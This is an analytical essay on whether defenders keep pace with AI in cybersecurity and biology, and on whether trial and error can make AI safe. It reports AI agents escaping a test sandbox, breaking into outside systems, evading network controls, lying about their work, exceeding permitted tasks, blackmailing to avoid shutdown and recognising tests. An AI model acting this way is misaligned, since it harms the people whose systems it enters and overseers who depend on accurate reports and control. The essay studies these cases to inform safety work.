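But when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, its researchers shifted most of the freed computing power to other models. In the part of its research that the company analyzed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, and increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Restricting only the most dangerous model may therefore delay that model without slowing AI research much overall.

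## Are defenders keeping up with AI in computer security and biology?

Computer security and biology are the best fields for checking whether defenses against AI arrive in time. People can count flaws, attacks and repairs in computer security, while the evidence in biology comes mostly from tests and laboratory trials.

### An encouraging precedent

In 1995 two programmers, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, released SATAN, a free program that searched computer networks for weaknesses. Critics expected it to arm every hacker on the internet. People later had similar worries about fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see which make it crash. A crash often reveals a flaw an attacker could use.

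Good fuzzers have been free for over a decade. Attackers use them, but defenders seem to have gained more. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). By 2025, it had helped to fix over 13,000 security flaws in about 1,000 projects.

A program's owner can search the code for flaws before releasing it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. An attacker who later finds the same flaw can't use it against those users. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that searching harder for software flaws eventually favors the defender. If AI is just a better version of fuzzers, which find flaws by feeding programs random or malformed inputs, it should eventually favor defenders too.

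But a fuzzer usually finds only the crash. Breaking in also requires an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get access. Writing one used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but AI can now do that too.

### How big a jump was Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes exploits for them on its own. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public but gave it, through Project Glasswing, to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. A month later, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

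Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about writing exploits and finding flaws. On a combination of about 15 tests, which mostly measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The 90 percent range is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but all of it is ahead of the trend.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organizations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so partners may have found more flaws mainly because they searched more. Other AI tools had already checked curl, a widely used program for transferring data, when Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

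Attackers need exploits, and defenders can use them too, although defenders mostly need to find flaws. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this may be one of Mythos's main practical benefits.

### Do more known flaws mean more attacks?

By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded software flaws for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German report. Another count reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In June, experts had expected about 66,000 for the whole year. A VulnCheck researcher credits AI with most of what the company is seeing. Some of the increase comes from two large databases that expanded their cataloging and added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing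 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

People can repair the flaws they know about, so a long list of known flaws isn't bad in itself. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. This shows that a rich company can now repair far more flaws than before, though the figure doesn't measure how many customers installed the repairs.

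Attackers still use only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. As the total grows, they use more flaws even if that share stays steady, as it has so far, though people often cite the steady share as good news. If attackers eventually use 1.4 percent of each year's flaws, they will use about 670 from 2025 and 1,400 from those recorded so far in 2026.

Direct counts suggest that attackers are using more flaws than before, but that the increase is smaller than the increase in known flaws. VulnCheck identified 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), and nearly 500 in the first half of 2026, a yearly rate about 13 percent higher. Google, which keeps a much shorter list, counted an average of 18 a month in 2026, up 71 percent from 10.5 in 2025.

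Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports more evidence for the optimists, from VulnCheck. Attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same share as for other flaws. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, so far, the best AI models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But attackers were getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

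If an attacker finds a flaw with AI and keeps it secret, these statistics won't include it until somebody notices the attack. They also don't measure how many victims each flaw affects, and attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against 100,000.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

AI has sped up the search for software flaws far more than the steps that follow. After AI reports a possible flaw, somebody has to confirm it, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Then every user has to install the repair.

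Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software shows a large backlog. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the company had reported 37,966 findings by November 2 but listed only 7,349 of them individually. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks those down.

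| Status of the listed findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to the people who maintain the software | 193 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Of the 5,083 flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, about 4 percent were marked as fixed. In May, 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14 percent, had been marked as fixed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. The two figures cover different mixtures of flaws, but the backlog is clearly growing. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after September and recorded 15 more repairs.

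Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones. Anthropic also didn't have enough people to check possible flaws, so as of October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000.

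The 217 repairs are a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, though. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the record omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly repair. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That is more than were publicly recorded worldwide from January to mid-November. This figure counts discoveries, so it doesn't show how many of the flaws remain open. But companies with enough staff can fix a great many. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and fixed them all in one release.

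### Slow organizations can end up worse off

Attackers can also use a repair to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old version of a program with the new one. They can then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that most of the growth in Google's count seems to come from attacks on flaws that were already public, and that AI may be helping attackers study the repairs. In one case, an AI tool run by defenders found a flaw in software for controlling computers remotely. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of the announcement, and five more groups soon followed.

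If defenders find and repair flaws faster, organizations and people who install updates quickly become safer, but slower ones may become less safe. Many hospitals, schools and factories are slow to update. A hospital can't easily switch off a scanner to update it, and the scanner may run on software that its manufacturer no longer supports.

In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw against computers without the patch, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts and forcing them to cancel thousands of appointments. With AI, attackers may be able to exploit a flaw within days of a patch's release.

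The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects this gap to widen. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the NCSC thinks that well-funded organizations will gain most from AI defenses, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets. The average organization could therefore become safer even as some, such as a local hospital, become easier to attack. The NCSC also concludes that people can't keep up by finding and repairing flaws one at a time. It wants companies to build software so that whole classes of flaws can't occur. This would most help organizations that are slow to repair flaws, but only after they replace their existing software.

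### Breaking into a well-defended network

Tests of complete attacks show what AI could do if nobody tried to stop it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

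AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models took over the target part of the network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI defending it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords.

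| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

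The most worrying result may be the low cost of an attack. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against only one real network in 20, and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each successful break-in would cost about $3,400 on average, including the failures. Many criminals could afford that, and an organization has to spend far more to secure a network.

But nobody knows how often the model would succeed outside the test. All 12 runs were against the same network, so they show that it is consistent there but not that it could break into most companies. Zero Energy was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks, and AISI had turned off one of Windows's security features for technical reasons. A real security team might also have noticed a model working in its network for 15 hours. The model also started with extra access, and getting in from outside is often a large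 part of an attack.

But many real networks are much easier targets than Zero Energy. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into well-defended organizations, or that it could evade a good security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

In an outside test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

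### How long does the head start last?

Criminals can't easily use the safeguard-free models that AISI tested. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse harmful requests and monitors how people use them. But other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, and users can remove their safeguards. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. The NCSC expects open-weight models to become as capable as Astra during 2027.

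A company that restricts a dangerous model gives defenders a head start of roughly half a year. Mozilla needed much less time than that to repair Firefox, but half a year isn't nearly enough for volunteer projects with hundreds of unread reports or for hospitals with ten-year-old machines.

The UK's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers combined cheap open-weight models with security-testing software, broke into some systems and knocked some services offline. None of the flaws they used were new, but they could now attack quickly, persistently and at low cost.

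That is partly reassuring, since familiar attacks have known defenses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as saying that the necessary tools and standards already exist, and that only the urgency is new. His advice includes fixing flaws within hours rather than days, and taking systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. But a hospital that took days or months to install updates would need more staff or new equipment to do it in hours.

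AI can also help with that work. Two British pilot projects used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. If AI learns to write and install repairs as reliably as it finds flaws, the backlog could shrink quickly. But defenders have to monitor their own AI tools. During a routine test, AISI's AI agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission.

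### Why defense is slower in biology

A programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw in an afternoon and send the fix to a billion computers overnight, but nobody can immunize a billion people that quickly.

Covid-19 shows how long a biological defense can take even when scientists work very fast. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But companies then had to test vaccines on people and manufacture them, and British and American regulators didn't authorize the first ones until December. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had killed at least 3 million people by the end of that year.

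Several governments now want to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even at that speed, if infections doubled every week and nothing else slowed them, they would multiply about 20,000-fold in those 100 days. Filtering indoor air would help against germs that have no vaccine yet, but someone has to install the equipment before the outbreak.

Many researchers think biology favors attack over defense once a dangerous germ exists, because attackers don't need regulators' approval and a contagious disease can spread with little further effort from them.

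Creating the germ is much harder. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons and apparently didn't make anyone ill. It later killed people with a chemical weapon. So people's safety has depended less on good defenses than on the difficulty of attacking, which AI might remove.

### Can AI turn a novice into a biologist?

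The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions and information about dangerous germs. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also says it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles still hinder novices.

AI helps novices do much better on written biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Those with language models answered questions about four times as accurately and did better than experts on several of the tests.

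The results in an actual laboratory were very different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over several weeks, the participants attempted tasks that represent the skills needed for working with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

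The trial didn't show that AI helped novices finish the whole job, but it can't rule out that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. So few people in either group finished that even a large effect on completion would have been hard to detect.

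The trial is the best evidence that people can know what to do and still be unable to do it, which supports Eric Xing's argument to CNN. But it tested AI from mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since. It also tested novices, and AI might be more helpful to people who already have some training. Volunteers may also give up sooner than a committed terrorist with years to practice.

Attackers also still need materials. Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, although laws often don't require it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software missed them. The researchers warned the software's makers before publishing, and the improved software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

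This defense came at roughly the speed of computer security because it was itself a computer program. It also has a limit that we would expect from Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. A screen that catches 97 percent of dangerous orders is very useful against someone who gets one try, but much less so against someone who can place 100 different orders without raising suspicion.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a biological AI model's training data. AISI tested this in October 2026 and found that it works, but that it may stop working if someone trains the model further. This is a serious weakness for models that anyone can download and train.

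### Cost, speed and the first blow

In both fields, a balance depends on whether people will pay for defense, whether they can repair damage quickly, and whether they can survive the first successful attack.

Computer security is expensive, but people already buy a lot of it because attacks cost them money every year. Britain recently promised £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a center to find flaws in important systems, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. But Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks organizations have been "doing tech on the cheap".

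Governments have less experience paying for protection against rare biological disasters. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid would cost the world almost $14 trillion in lost output by 2024. By Tabarrok's reasoning, almost any effective defense against a danger of that size should be worth buying. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress provided little of it.

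Fixing a computer security flaw takes hours to months, or years in some old equipment. In biology, developing a vaccine took most of a year in the best case so far, and people in poor countries then waited much longer to get it. AI may shorten vaccine design considerably. But Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in only days in 2020, so most of the time left to save is in testing, manufacturing and distribution.

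The two fields differ most in how well people could recover from a first major attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Nearly all were working again within two weeks. A deliberate attack could be much worse and kill large numbers of people, especially if it destroyed data or cut off electricity for months. But most computer attacks leave survivors who can rebuild their systems and learn from the attack, so a balance between attack and defense could still emerge after terrible losses. A sufficiently deadly and contagious germ might leave too few people to recover in this way.

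For computer security, the equilibrium view looks plausible for software whose owners can afford to use AI and whose users update quickly. It looks much weaker for organizations that can't keep up, and judging by 2026, their number may grow before it shrinks. In biology, the present calm depends on attacks remaining difficult, and few defenses are ready if they become easy. We would learn more about whether they are getting easier from a new laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 than from any number of written tests. If many novices finished the tasks, governments would have to build the defenses they declined to fund after Covid, and do so within a few years.

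## Can trial and error make AI safe?

Most technologies became safe because people saw failures, survived them and corrected the cause, as aircraft designers did after the Comet crashes. The same method might make AI safe even if training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals, because developers would notice what a model does wrong and train the next one better. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that trial and error works for small faults but not for fatal ones.

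### Why the decisive test may come only once

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future of AI into two periods. At first, no AI can overpower humanity, so any AI that tries will fail and people can learn from the attempt. Later, an AI could succeed. Developers have to test in the first period, but they need to know how the AI will behave in the second. If they get it wrong, nobody will be left to fix the mistake.

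They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on Earth for as long as they like, but after launch they can only send it instructions, and only while its radio works. In 1982, NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a faulty command that overwrote the data it used to aim its antenna. NASA lost contact and couldn't send a correction. A misaligned AI that deliberately stopped people from retraining it would create the same problem.

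Tests reveal less about a capable AI with the wrong goals than about an aircraft wing or an electrical wire, because the AI may understand that its makers will retrain it if it misbehaves. It then has a reason to behave well until they can no longer retrain it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. No sensible developer would create such a situation as a test, so the evidence has to come from situations in which a rebellion would fail.

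Passing tests might prove very little, because an AI that hides its goals and waits for a chance to act on them could pass too. Suppose an AI passes all 5,000 of a developer's tests. A trustworthy AI would do that, but so would a deceptive one that never slips, so the perfect score gives no reason to prefer either explanation. If the deceptive AI slips on an average of one test in 1,000, it has a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>) of giving itself away. The danger is greatest if AI becomes almost flawless at hiding its goals before anyone catches a less skilled one doing it.

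OpenAI accepts that people can't learn from some disasters afterward. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm as one of the company's criteria for deciding which dangers to prepare for in advance.

### The case for learning one model at a time

OpenAI has argued for years that gradual release makes AI safer. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and published larger and larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. In a 2023 essay on planning for human-level AI, it wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt to it. Developers also learn things from real use that they would miss in a laboratory. If a company worked in secret until it had superintelligence, there would be only one chance to make it safe.

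Some alignment researchers think the single try is now unlikely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from March 2026, quotes Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as saying that safeguards can develop step by step along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, doesn't expect any new model to gain a sudden, decisive advantage over everyone else. Training one costs too much, it improves fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. David Dalrymple, who directs a program at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent in January. (All three formed these views before the Hugging Face break-in.)

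Gradual progress is a good answer to the worry about patient AIs. The first AI that tries to deceive its makers will probably be bad at it, so researchers could catch and study it. They can also build misaligned models on purpose, which they call "model organisms" after the fruit flies that biologists breed, to find out which methods reveal and correct the misalignment. They may not need a full theory first. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people used steam engines long before they understood the physics.

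Small steps make progress safer only if people correct faults between them. Ten steps with a 1 percent chance of disaster each carry a total risk of 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>), about the same as one big jump with a 10 percent chance. Even smooth progress can be too fast to leave time for corrections.

Building AI in small steps also doesn't remove the moment when a rebellion could first succeed. An employee who gets the key to the vault on Tuesday has the same character as on Monday, but Tuesday is the first day he could steal the money. Likewise, an AI only slightly more capable than its predecessor could be the first with a real chance of winning. Its predecessors would be nearly as capable and could help guard against it, if they were trustworthy themselves. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there will be a first time, but how dangerous it will be depends partly on how well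 developers find and fix faults before then.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a serious failure that people could learn from. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had run the models without their usual safeguards because it meant to keep them in an isolated test environment, but they escaped through a software flaw. OpenAI then disclosed many more incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that its agents had also broken into Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum, and had posted users' images on photo-sharing sites more than 50 times. OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

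OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the two-week pause that followed. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the models OpenAI planned to release next. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which had previously missed some training and other work in which models used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

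A month later, another agent got around OpenAI's restrictions. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and sent 18 questions to a public chatbot, including four about other ways to reach the internet. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case, the evidence-based argument that the work was safe, that the model couldn't get online. The monitoring system raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

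OpenAI caught this fault while the damage was still small. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and made large repairs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That would have helped in September, when the delay was in the shutdown, but it can't help if nobody notices a problem.

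OpenAI also cut its most advanced training off from the live internet. Business Standard reports that after July it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, but its own AI testers found weaknesses in almost all of them. Cutting the connections removes a whole class of faults, an approach Britain's NCSC recommends for ordinary software. But UA.News reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system by October 23.

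All of these repairs were to the barriers around the AI. OpenAI said its training already penalized what the agent did in September. The agent did it anyway, and OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. Barriers can't be a complete solution, because customers want agents that can use the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, explains that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment as models gain wider access. The pauses show that OpenAI can catch faults and improve its containment, but not that it can fix the behavior that made containment necessary.

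### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up early. The persistence that helps an agent overcome an obstacle may also lead it to ignore a limit. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to find the right balance.

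Here a developer clearly caught a fault before it reached the public, and accepted some loss to do so. The case also weakens the hope that each generation of models will behave better than the last. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault. It planned to find the cause, keep the underlying model and reward it for correct behavior, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that passes the tests its predecessor failed may no longer have the fault, or it may have learned to recognize the tests.

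Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, of which 80 have faults that the tests reveal, 5 have faults that the tests miss, and 15 have none. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real proportions. Rejecting the 80 versions that fail leaves 20, and the share with faults falls from 85 percent to 25 percent. That is a big improvement, but the tests can't find any of the faults that remain. If the developer then retrains the 80 rejected versions until they pass, some will become safe and others may end up with hidden faults.

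### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude 4 models sometimes did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main cause was that nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough for chatbots but not for models that could take actions. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since a method that had worked failed when the AI gained new abilities. But nobody was hurt, and the researchers could try again.

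Researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma. The amounts of training material are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
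| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the scores but didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because developers can no longer see the problem, though most of it remains. This happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Balancing rigor and utility* gives another reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's scores. When the model showed no misalignment in an evaluation, researchers found that it had recognized the test.

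The training on advice is better evidence of a real fix. In those examples the AI wasn't facing the dilemma itself and had no tools, yet the training improved the AI's own conduct in the test and in a broader audit. In related experiments, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging given Pachocki's warning that intensive training can weaken good behavior. But the experiments used older models that could not have defeated their makers. They show that good behavior can carry over from one safe situation to another, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it may not carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones.

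Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier result, because some training carries over and much of it doesn't. Developers can't yet reliably predict which training will carry over. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can still adopt different values, depending on which documents they learned from beforehand, so developers can't judge a model's values from its alignment training alone.

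Lindsey also reports that newer models are harder to check. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Pachocki described Astra as significantly better aligned than Sol. Astra can be both better aligned and harder to monitor, but an improvement in alignment is worth less if it is harder to confirm. Of all the evidence from 2026, this trend gives the most reason to worry that faults are becoming harder to detect.

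Some evidence suggests that tests still work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often think about what a test is looking for. Surprisingly, they obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so they weren't behaving well only because they were being tested. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. These results are about present models, and OpenAI warns that evidence that was convincing for one generation may not be enough for the next.

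Evan Hubinger took a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, November 2025). He called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. The incidents of 2026 make "pretty well aligned" look somewhat generous.

### Are these AIs going rogue?

Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, published in the magazine *Noema*, that neither the blackmail nor the Hugging Face break-in is evidence of rogue AI. They say a truly general intelligence would notice when carrying out an instruction literally had become absurd, and would question the plan. In their view, language models can't do this. They describe the models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions have begun. They therefore see the apparent rebellion as a sign of the limits of the models' intelligence.

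The blackmail experiments partly support this. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It misbehaved more when the test gave it a name other than Claude. If misbehavior usually has this cause, trial and error should work fairly well, because an AI that merely continues a story has no plan of its own to hide until it can win. (It might still continue a story about an AI that hides its plans.)

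The argument is less convincing for more capable AI. A system can understand what people meant without caring about it, just as a tax lawyer may know exactly what a law was for and still use the loophole. Archer and Suhendra's distinction also makes little difference to the victims, since an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers because it misunderstood its task does as much damage as one that wanted to. They agree that these systems pose risks. Their essay gives a good reason not to treat every incident as an attempted takeover, but it doesn't show that later systems will be easy to correct.

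### What a working feedback loop would have to show

For trial and error to make AI safe, developers would have to find faults that nobody had described beforehand. Anthropic tested whether this was possible in 2025, when one team trained a model with a hidden goal and four other teams investigated it. Three found the goal. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not study its training data or internal workings, did not. Developers would need to repeat such tests with each new generation of models, and with models that try to avoid discovery.

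Trial and error would also have to find rare faults. If a model completes 3 million tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million, by the same reasoning as for the 81 years without nuclear war. But at that rate, a model that does 100 million tasks a day could still fail 100 times a day. People can live with this and learn from each failure if the damage is limited. But no practical amount of ordinary use could show that a potentially fatal fault is rare enough, so developers would need to understand why the model behaves well.

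For trial and error to make AI safe, fixes would have to work on tests that weren't used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop fixes for ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the fixes of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This suggests that AI could make fixes much faster. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, so the experiment doesn't show that AI could fix a fault that no test detects.

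Developers should also be able to predict how the next model will behave before they test it. OpenAI's safety case in September was such a prediction, and it was wrong about internet access. AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest network. Several generations of correct predictions would be much better evidence than one model's excellent scores, because the dangerous step is always to a model nobody has tested yet.

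For trial and error to work, faults would have to stay visible as models improve. If a model's written reasoning becomes a less useful guide to what it is doing, developers will need another way to see this. Lindsey reports progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. Outsiders are also starting to check models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will test whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether they have tried to, and whether their reasoning would reveal this. It can publish unfavorable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

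Finally, developers would have to stop when they find a fault they can't fix. Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, although no incident had forced it to (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each new level of capability, and that the first check focus on whether people can still monitor the model (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). But people inside the companies don't all trust them to be that careful. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and called for a change of culture (Zvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

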